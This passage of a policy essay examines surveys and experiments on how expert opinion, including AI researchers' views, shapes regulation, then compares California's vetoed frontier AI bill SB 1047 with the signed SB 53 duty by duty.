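That result does not show that professors opposed these measures, because each professor appears to have chosen only one option. Suppose 100 professors split almost evenly among seven measures, giving each about 14 votes. Any of the seven would pass unanimously if every professor also accepted the other six, but each would lose by about 86 to 14 if professors accepted only their favourite. The survey percentages would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask about each measure separately.

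Few specific proposals have had even that much testing. The table sets out what these surveys and the University College London one found.

| Proposal | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutions review possible harms before publication | 524 conference authors, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 59% agree |
| Government stockpile of computing chips | 216 US professors, October 2023 (Axios) | 55% favour it or lean towards it |
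| Creators' permission before companies train on their work | AI researchers in many countries, 2024 (University College London) | 47% of academics and 43% of company researchers agree |
| New federal agency as the regulator | 213 US professors, summer 2023 (Generation Lab) | 37% choose it |
| Global organisation or treaty as the regulator | The same 213 professors | 22% choose it |
| Liability, human oversight or any other single method | The same 213 professors | No method gets more than 16% |
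| Licences, compute thresholds, required safety tests, incident reports, outside audits or security standards | – | No figures on support |

Only the top two proposals have majority support, and neither is a safety law. The chip stockpile was meant to prevent shortages, so it would help people build AI. Review before publication is closer to safety work, but Zhang and colleagues described it as "a strong norm or policy" of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, which universities and companies would adopt for themselves. It was supported by 59% of respondents, including 39% of respondents who agreed only somewhat. A researcher who is happy to discuss a paper's dangers with colleagues might still strongly object to needing a government official's approval to publish it.

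In the same survey, 84% of researchers thought that authors must always share a broad description of their methods, but only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. So in 2019, most researchers allowed for some exceptions to open release. This is far from showing that they supported a legal ban on publishing a model's weights, because someone can think sharing should be optional and still want the researcher to make that choice.

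None of these surveys included a question about a specific bill. The opposing letters on SB 1047 show that researchers and AI company staff held strong views on both sides, but not how many in the field shared them. A bill's sponsor can cite Pew's finding that most responding experts feared too little regulation, and an opponent can cite a letter, but neither source shows what researchers in general think of the bill. Lobbyists can therefore each present their own proposal as the one researchers want.

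Support for regulation could easily fall if a survey question specifies a duty, a threshold and a regulator. For example, researchers who want strict rules may still reject compute thresholds. Support could also rise if a narrow, well-drafted rule reassured people who had imagined something worse.

Pollsters have put more concrete proposals to the public. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California in summer 2025 and found that they wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems for safety and provide detailed plans for preventing harm. Pollsters could just as easily ask researchers the same question, and also ask them whether such tests exist and how much they trust them.

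Even majority support for a specific law would not show that researchers would help carry it out. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Of those surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These were only stated intentions, and threatening to resign is easier in a survey than at work. But in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a military computer vision programme, and Google then decided not to renew its contract. Pew and CFR asked nothing comparable about safety law, such as whether researchers would report a dangerous test result to a regulator or take a lower salary to work for one.

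## Experiments on lawmakers, on scientists who take sides and on persuading researchers

Unlike a survey of researchers' views on regulation, an experiment can show what caused those views and whether officials care about them. The experimenter randomly chooses who receives a message. If the people who received it then behave differently from those who didn't, and both groups are large, the message is very probably the reason. Political scientists and economists have run such experiments on legislators, mayors and the public. Almost nobody has run one on machine learning researchers, although the warning about lost support is a claim about them.

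### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to AI policy. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the rest, for comparison, gave only the think tank's background. Each kind had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

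The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if it clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background email, about 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. With roughly 2,400 offices receiving each kind of email, a gap that small between expert information and stories could easily be chance, and the Schiffs concluded that stories worked as well as expertise. The emails about ethics also did as well as those about competition.

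They had seen good reasons to expect legislators to rely especially on technical information for a subject as complex as AI, so the result surprised them. It counts a little against the common view, but a click takes only a second, and a staff member may have made it. The comparison email also offered less, since it linked only to the think tank's website. Most importantly, the experiment compared two ways of presenting AI policy. It didn't test the effect of telling some offices that researchers agreed on a rule and others that they were divided, so it can't show whether expert consensus moves legislators.

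Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, which fits Haas's expectation that officials are most open to advice when an issue is new. Offices in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, also engaged more, even though less professional legislatures have a greater need for outside information.

Getting a legislator's attention is also different from winning support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A story about a wrongful arrest might likewise bring a legislator to a webinar without increasing her support for the bill, or might even reduce it.

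The Schiffs found no difference between the parties, but they ran their experiment in 2021, when AI was not yet a partisan issue in most statehouses. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, trace how American AI policymaking became divided after looking bipartisan at first. Republicans and Democrats might now respond differently to the same emails.

In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and gave each of them four briefings, chosen at random from the 16 he had prepared on real bills. He could then compare the same legislator's position on bills with and without a briefing, so differences in party or temperament between legislators could not explain the result. The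 Niskanen Center introduced his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, Zelizer worked inside the legislature, and legislators may trust a caucus briefing more than one from a company or a campaign group.

### Telling mayors what works

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) went further and measured whether governments adopted a policy. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which was holding a convention for mayors. From a sample of 1,818 municipalities, they randomly chose 881 and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session on tax research. The presenter described several trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

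Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32% were. Attending the session raised adoption by 10 percentage points, but most invited mayors stayed away, so the invitation raised it by only about four points. The result is still strong evidence that research can change what a government does, because the outcome was a real policy more than a year later.

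The mayors may have responded to something other than the evidence. Some may just have learned that reminder letters existed, though a third of the comparison group already used them. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a plain recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well. They found no increase in the use of another common policy, financial rewards for paying taxes, which suggests that the session did more than make mayors think about taxes.

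Reminder letters are an easy case for expert influence, and the team chose them partly because they are cheap and simple. A mayor can order them without much help from anyone else, and they bring in money. No industry loses from them, so nobody had a reason to hire an expert to dispute the trials. By contrast, a law requiring independent audits of frontier models would need a majority in a legislature, its costs would fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists, and no one has run trials of whether such audits prevent harm. The Brazilian result shows that lack of information can hold a policy back, but it is weak evidence about policies that well-informed opponents are holding back.

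A separate experiment by the same team measured how much weight officials give to evidence. The researchers asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official could then pay to learn the result of a randomly chosen study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to pay about $36, and most changed their estimates after learning the result. In the first round, they moved about 37% of the way from their own guess to the study's result. At that rate, an official who expected a gain of 0.2 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.6 would have moved to about 0.35.

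About a quarter of the officials didn't change their beliefs at all, and the rest paid too little attention to the size of the study. Under standard assumptions, a study with ten times as many participants deserves ten times as much weight relative to the reader's prior belief. A Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as a Jamaican one, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. One American study was 37.9 times as large as another, and they gave it 5.4 times the relative weight.

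This is the closest thing to a test of whether legislators give less weight to experts who all rely on one source. To do so, legislators have to judge how much independent evidence is behind each endorsement, which is harder than reading the number of participants in a study. If officials underreact to the number of participants when they are shown it, they probably underreact to shared sources too.

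### A climate scientist on Facebook

Experts who want to influence policy also worry that if they take sides, people will no longer trust them enough to listen. In summer 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on more than 1,200 American adults, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, the posts covered six levels of advocacy, from discussing new evidence to arguing for a particular policy.

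People found Wilson about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he reported evidence. Even arguing for cutting emissions from coal plants did not reduce his credibility, which fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Most of the posts did not noticeably reduce trust in scientists in general.

The posts were mild, however. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated all the statements as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man who fits the stereotype of a scientist, so people may tolerate more advocacy from him than from other scientists. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the study in a commentary but warned scientists not to treat it as "a green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

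Much the same team then tried to find out why nuclear power was different. Beall, Myers and colleagues (*Controversy matters*, 2017) had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece by Wilson on one of four subjects. In one version he only described the danger. In another he also proposed a law to warn people about it, for example with signs about hand washing to prevent flu. In a third he proposed a law imposing a solution, such as compulsory flu shots. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with describing the danger alone. A separate group had rated how controversial each compulsory measure was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

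| Subject | Controversy of the compulsory measure | Effect of proposing it | Effect of proposing a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4.10 | −0.38 | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Climate change | 3.82 | +0.01 (could be chance) | +0.29 |
| Marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 (could be chance) | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Severe weather | 3.17 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

The more controversial the compulsory measure, the worse it was for the scientist who proposed it. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, and chance alone would produce this order one time in 24, but the pattern agrees with the result on nuclear power. Advocacy as such did Wilson little harm and sometimes helped him, perhaps because readers thought he wanted to serve the public. Advocating something that many readers already disliked did hurt him.

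For AI, this suggests that a researcher could call for incident reports without losing much trust, since hardly anyone seems to object strongly to them, but might lose some people's trust by calling for a licence to train large models. The readers in these experiments were ordinary Americans, who may not find the same AI rules controversial as researchers do.

### A journal endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Floyd Zhang of Stanford University showed about half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the rest an announcement about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' rating of how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message,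 and their rating of how unbiased it was by 0.63.

The distrust also affected what participants did. Later in the survey, Zhang offered them articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters who hadn't seen the endorsement, 37.1% asked for the article from *Nature*. The figure was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more after reading the endorsement, but far too little to offset the loss of trust among Trump supporters. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of either candidate.

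Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These declines are between a sixth and a quarter as large as those for *Nature* itself, so supporters mainly lost trust in the journal.

In Kotcher's experiment, Wilson backed a policy, whereas *Nature* backed a politician. Zhang explains the two results with Donner's earlier scale, which runs from reporting facts to urging particular political tactics. Telling people how to vote is close to the tactics end. On this account, the risk grows with the degree of advocacy.

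Beall's results suggest that degree is only part of the explanation. Wilson's proposals for compulsory flu shots and for a compulsory measure on severe weather went equally far, but he lost credibility for one and gained some for the other. The number of readers who already opposed the position also seems to matter. An American presidential candidate has tens of millions of committed opponents, far more than almost any policy on coal plants. *Values in environmental research*, which reports two further experiments, also found some evidence that people's view of a scientist who states his or her values depends on whether they share those values.

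The way the teams reported their results explains only part of the gap. Zhang looked at each side separately, and an average can hide losses on one side. This nearly explains the gap for trust in scientists in general. If we average Zhang's Trump and Biden supporters together, their belief that scientists are well informed fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies would report as no effect. But average trust in *Nature* itself still fell by about 0.27. Kotcher's team had also looked at conservatives, who trusted Wilson less than other people did whether or not he advocated anything.

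Surprise also affected how much trust people lost. Before showing any message, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought *Nature* was to have endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Readers expect a climate scientist to want climate action, but many don't expect a journal to endorse a presidential candidate. An organisation already known for campaigning may therefore lose less trust from another campaign than a university laboratory or a scientific society would.

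Zhang measured trust only once, minutes after people read the message, so the effect may have faded within a week. He showed that learning of the endorsement can reduce trust, but how much it reduced trust in 2020 depends on how many people heard about it.

As long as a safety bill has supporters in both parties, a researcher who signs a letter for it is in much the same position as Wilson. If the bill becomes one party's cause, signing looks more like endorsing that party, and the other party's voters may stop listening to the researcher on technical questions too.

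### What machine learning researchers liked to read

All of these experiments measured the responses of officials or the public. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes their fear of losing the public's trust from their fear that fellow scientists will doubt their objectivity. The warning about AI campaigns is closer to the second fear, because it is about what specialists will think.

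Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, put a related question to machine learning researchers directly. Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The authors rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

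1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk on how researchers see current and future AI
3. Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

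Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Participants complained in their comments about philosophical arguments, speculation and a focus on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. The texts at the bottom of the list were popular among people already worried about AI, including Gates and Burns.

The exact ranking is not reliable. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap of that size would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Everyone also went through the material in the same order. Carlsmith and Cotra came straight after Steinhardt, the eventual favourite, and the contrast may have lowered their scores. Shuffling the order for each participant would have ruled this out.

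Several readers who replied to the copy of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection, that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and, according to one reader, make no explicit claim about existential risk. Another reader thought an article on an entirely different subject could have won. Participants could also see who had written each piece, so they may have been rating the writers' standing in the field. One reader suggested swapping the names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted they would have the money or the access to researchers to test it.

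Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the exercise seemed to assume the arguments were right and only their presentation was wrong. Researchers who know the arguments and reject them may have good reasons. This is a fair point about how campaigners might use the results. If experts find a case for a law unconvincing because it is weak, a version they like better would win their support without giving legislators any more reason to pass the law.

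The exercise was a small pilot for choosing reading lists, and it is useful for that purpose. It also offers a little support for the idea that the messenger and the tone matter to researchers. It can't show whether a campaign for regulation would put researchers off, because none of the texts was part of one and there was no control group that read nothing.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a design much closer to the one needed. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about dangers from technology, including the same piece by Russell, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, among them "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes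 time". Before reading, only 17% agreed with that statement, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This does not settle the question. With about 28 people per passage, a comparison between two passages would reliably detect only a difference of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is nearly as large as the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement on Trump supporters. And the passages argued that AI is dangerous, which may affect readers quite differently from a campaign to restrict their work.

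### The missing experiment

No published randomised experiment seems to have tested whether campaigning for AI regulation changes machine learning researchers' attitudes. Such an experiment would be feasible, since a similar survey has already been done. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers with papers at major AI conferences about whether AI could be conscious, and randomly assigned them different versions of some questions. In the survey, 41% agreed and 40% disagreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience. If researchers are as evenly split on other rules, a campaign could move them in either direction.

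An experiment could take one concrete rule, such as compulsory incident reports, and vary only how researchers hear about it. Five groups would be enough to tell the main explanations apart.

| What the group reads | What to compare it with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| A news item about AI that doesn't mention law | – | – |
| A neutral description of the rule | The news item | Whether the proposal itself changes opinions |
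| A polite letter for the rule from a campaign group | The neutral description | Whether campaigning for the rule helps or hurts |
| A letter from the same group that calls AI researchers reckless | The polite letter | Whether hostility makes it worse |
| The polite letter, signed by a scientific society | The same letter from the campaign group | Whether researchers react to who is asking |

Everyone would then answer the same questions, which would ask separately about the rule, regulation in general and the people campaigning for the rule. To measure researchers' willingness to help carry out the rule, the survey could end with a real offer, like Zhang's offer of vaccine articles. This could be a link to join a government's list of volunteer reviewers for safety tests. Asking researchers beforehand what they expect of the campaign group would show whether surprise matters, as it did with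 *Nature*. A second survey some months later would show whether any effect lasts.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough researchers. If half of them support the rule at the start, an experiment that splits 582 people into two groups could reliably detect a change of about 12 percentage points. With the 2,778 who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it could detect a change of about five points between two groups, or about eight between any two of five groups. Only the largest survey would detect a small loss of support.

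Scott Alexander's fear about recruitment would be even harder to test, because it concerns the few researchers who might move into safety work. If 5% of researchers would normally accept the offer at the end of the survey, detecting a drop to 2.5% caused by a campaign would take about 900 people in each group, and detecting a drop to 4% would take about 6,700. A smaller survey could therefore fail to detect the loss of one potential recruit in five.

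Reading a letter in a survey is also very different from experiencing a campaign that goes on for years, with protests outside the office and arguments among colleagues. Evaluators could study a real campaign if the group running it chose at random which universities to visit first. They would survey researchers at all the universities before the campaign starts and again before it reaches the second half of them. They would have to assign whole universities rather than individuals, since people who share a laboratory talk to each other, so they would need more researchers for the same precision. Researchers also talk across universities and read the same news, so the comparison would capture the effect of local campaigning but miss that of national publicity. The delay would make little difference to the campaigners if they couldn't visit every university at once anyway.

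## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Much else changed in that year, so this rough comparison can't settle why only one bill became law, but it can rule out some explanations.

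### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would also have covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

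The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

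Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. The developer had to follow this protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and withhold the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

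The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve updates to the compute threshold.

If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also sue for damages. Courts would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a developer whose model contributed to a disaster would not automatically be liable.

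### Who took which side

The field's best-known researchers disagreed publicly about the bill. On 7 August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and legislative leaders to support it. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Hinton.

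Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had published her objections in the magazine *Fortune* a day earlier. She predicted that the bill would do the most damage to the parts of the field already at a disadvantage (Li, 2024). Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill was a "light touch" first step. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not.

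Many less famous researchers also took sides. After the veto, the bill's sponsors said its supporters included more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier companies (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* lists Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, among the critics. These names show that the field was divided, but not how evenly. The employees' signatures are some evidence that company researchers will back rules that could cost their employers money.

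The companies were also divided. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that risks to national security, such as the spread of biological weapons, were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic thought the amended bill was good on balance. The four professors complained that some investors dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood AI's marginal risks, the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

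Fortune (2024) reported in August that eight members of Congress and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill and sided with Li. Eight business and policy groups then asked Newsom for a veto in a letter reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The first source their letter cites is the letter from the members of Congress. Newsom would therefore have been wrong to count Li, the members of Congress and the coalition as three independent objections, just as a legislator would be wrong to treat three experts as independent if they had all read the same company's report.

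The sponsors had not expected so much opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, thought the bill's demands were "super-reasonable". Wiener admitted that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

### Objections to the wording and to the premise

Legislators amended SB-1047 several times in response to objections to its wording. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, an early letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The final bill required only reasonable care, but the institute still signed the request for a veto.

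Li's main concern was open-weight models. She thought the bill would cripple academic research, which depends on them. Hardly any university could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected academics mainly if companies had stopped releasing their models' weights. The shutdown requirement gave companies an obvious reason to stop, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Amendments therefore limited the requirement to models "controlled by the developer".

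Before releasing a model, the developer still had to judge whether modified copies would pose an unreasonable risk, and it could not recall the model if that judgment was wrong. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, had raised this kind of concern in May and repeated it when asking for a veto. Democrats on the House Science Committee also worried that the bill would hurt competition, since open models give small firms access to the market.

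Li also objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the bill did not require developers to foresee every use, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a few kinds of extreme harm. That accurately describes the final text, but nobody could know how a court would interpret "reasonable", and a cautious company might have kept a model closed to avoid the legal risk.

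The amendments did not answer another criticism of the cost threshold. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that the price of computing falls quickly, so a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less than the threshold and escape regulation entirely. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation.

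Some opponents rejected the bill's premise, so no amendment could have satisfied them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The four professors agreed that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them probable enough to justify safety testing. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much evidence is needed to justify a law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent governments from collecting it.

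### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

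The third reason resembles the complaint that members of Congress made about evidence. The first overlaps with the criticism of the cost threshold, but it is a strange reason to reject a bill. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate more models, and the business groups were not asking for that.

Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He didn't mention open-weight models, academic research, the shutdown duty or developers' liability, so his stated reasons didn't include Li's most specific objections. He nevertheless chose her to help write what followed the veto.

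### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. It looked as if Newsom had chosen an expert who already agreed with him, as Haas had warned that officials sometimes do.

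The group consulted more widely than that suggests. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed its draft, as did Stoica, who had criticised the bill. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. It published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that outsiders test the companies' claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report harmful incidents. It called this approach "trust but verify".

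They also had evidence that had not existed at the time of the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to a new model in May because it could not rule out that they were needed. This partly answers the complaint that there was little evidence of danger, although much of the new evidence came from the companies' own tests.

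Bommasani and colleagues found no expert consensus on the danger. Some experts thought that society-wide harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks or loss of control was decades away, while others thought it could happen within months. People who responded to the draft also disagreed about compute thresholds. Some considered them necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, though all acknowledged that thresholds have serious flaws. The group offered a way to legislate despite these disagreements, since researchers who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree that companies should publish what they know about it.

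### The two bills, duty by duty

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law that Newsom signed. The table compares the law with SB 1047 and the working group's advice.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Don't rely on compute alone, and be wary of general measures of company size |
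| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | No figure |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Publish safety practices |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report | Publish the results of testing before release |
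| Shutdown | Required | Not required | No recommendation |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Outside assessment is "essential", and researchers who do it need legal protection |
| Incidents | Developer reports within 72 hours | Developer reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may also report | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users |
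| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | Consider protecting more people and more kinds of disclosure |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | No figure |
| Updating definitions | Agency changes the compute threshold, with the board's approval | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Make thresholds and measures easy to change |

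The working group clearly influenced the wording of SB 53. The law names the group in its opening findings and repeats one of its eight principles almost word for word. It also follows the group's advice by letting both developers and the public report incidents, whereas SB 1047 had provided only for reports from developers. A new requirement that companies send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally follows the group's advice too.

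But SB 1047 had included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections long before the working group reported, so these ideas can't have come from the group's recommendations. They may still have made it easier for Newsom to accept duties he had rejected as part of a stronger bill.

The law also departs from some of the group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues considered outside assessment essential, but a developer can comply with SB 53 by explaining its approach to it. The law gives no special protection to independent researchers who test models. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, as the group's advice on thresholds suggested, and supporters praised this clause in a letter that appears in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). In the final law, a department can only recommend changes to the definition.

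If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model and then committed a first violation that put the public in imminent danger, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, besides any damages. Under SB 53 it is $1 million. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can be fined just for failing to publish its safety plan. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have needed to show harm or an imminent threat to obtain the main penalty, though a court could have ordered the developer to comply.

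### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Legislative support changed little between the two bills. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 45 to 7, and the Senate by 29 to 8 in the final vote that LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The main question is therefore why the governor treated the two bills differently.

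Two of the objections in Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, so they don't explain why he signed the later bill. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it too leaves out small, specialised models. It also applies regardless of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Newsom may have found these faults more tolerable in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information, but in that case he signed SB 53 because its duties were weaker.

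SB 53 does not impose a shutdown duty, require audits, ban risky releases or create a new right to sue for damages when a model causes harm. The law's findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying required little change from them.

The effect of the working group's report is harder to assess. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the report gave him a basis for one. But he appointed the group himself after deciding that he wanted some kind of law, so the report may have justified his decision more than it caused it. We can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of SB 53's weaker duties, because we don't know whether he would have signed SB 53 without a report, or SB 1047 with one.

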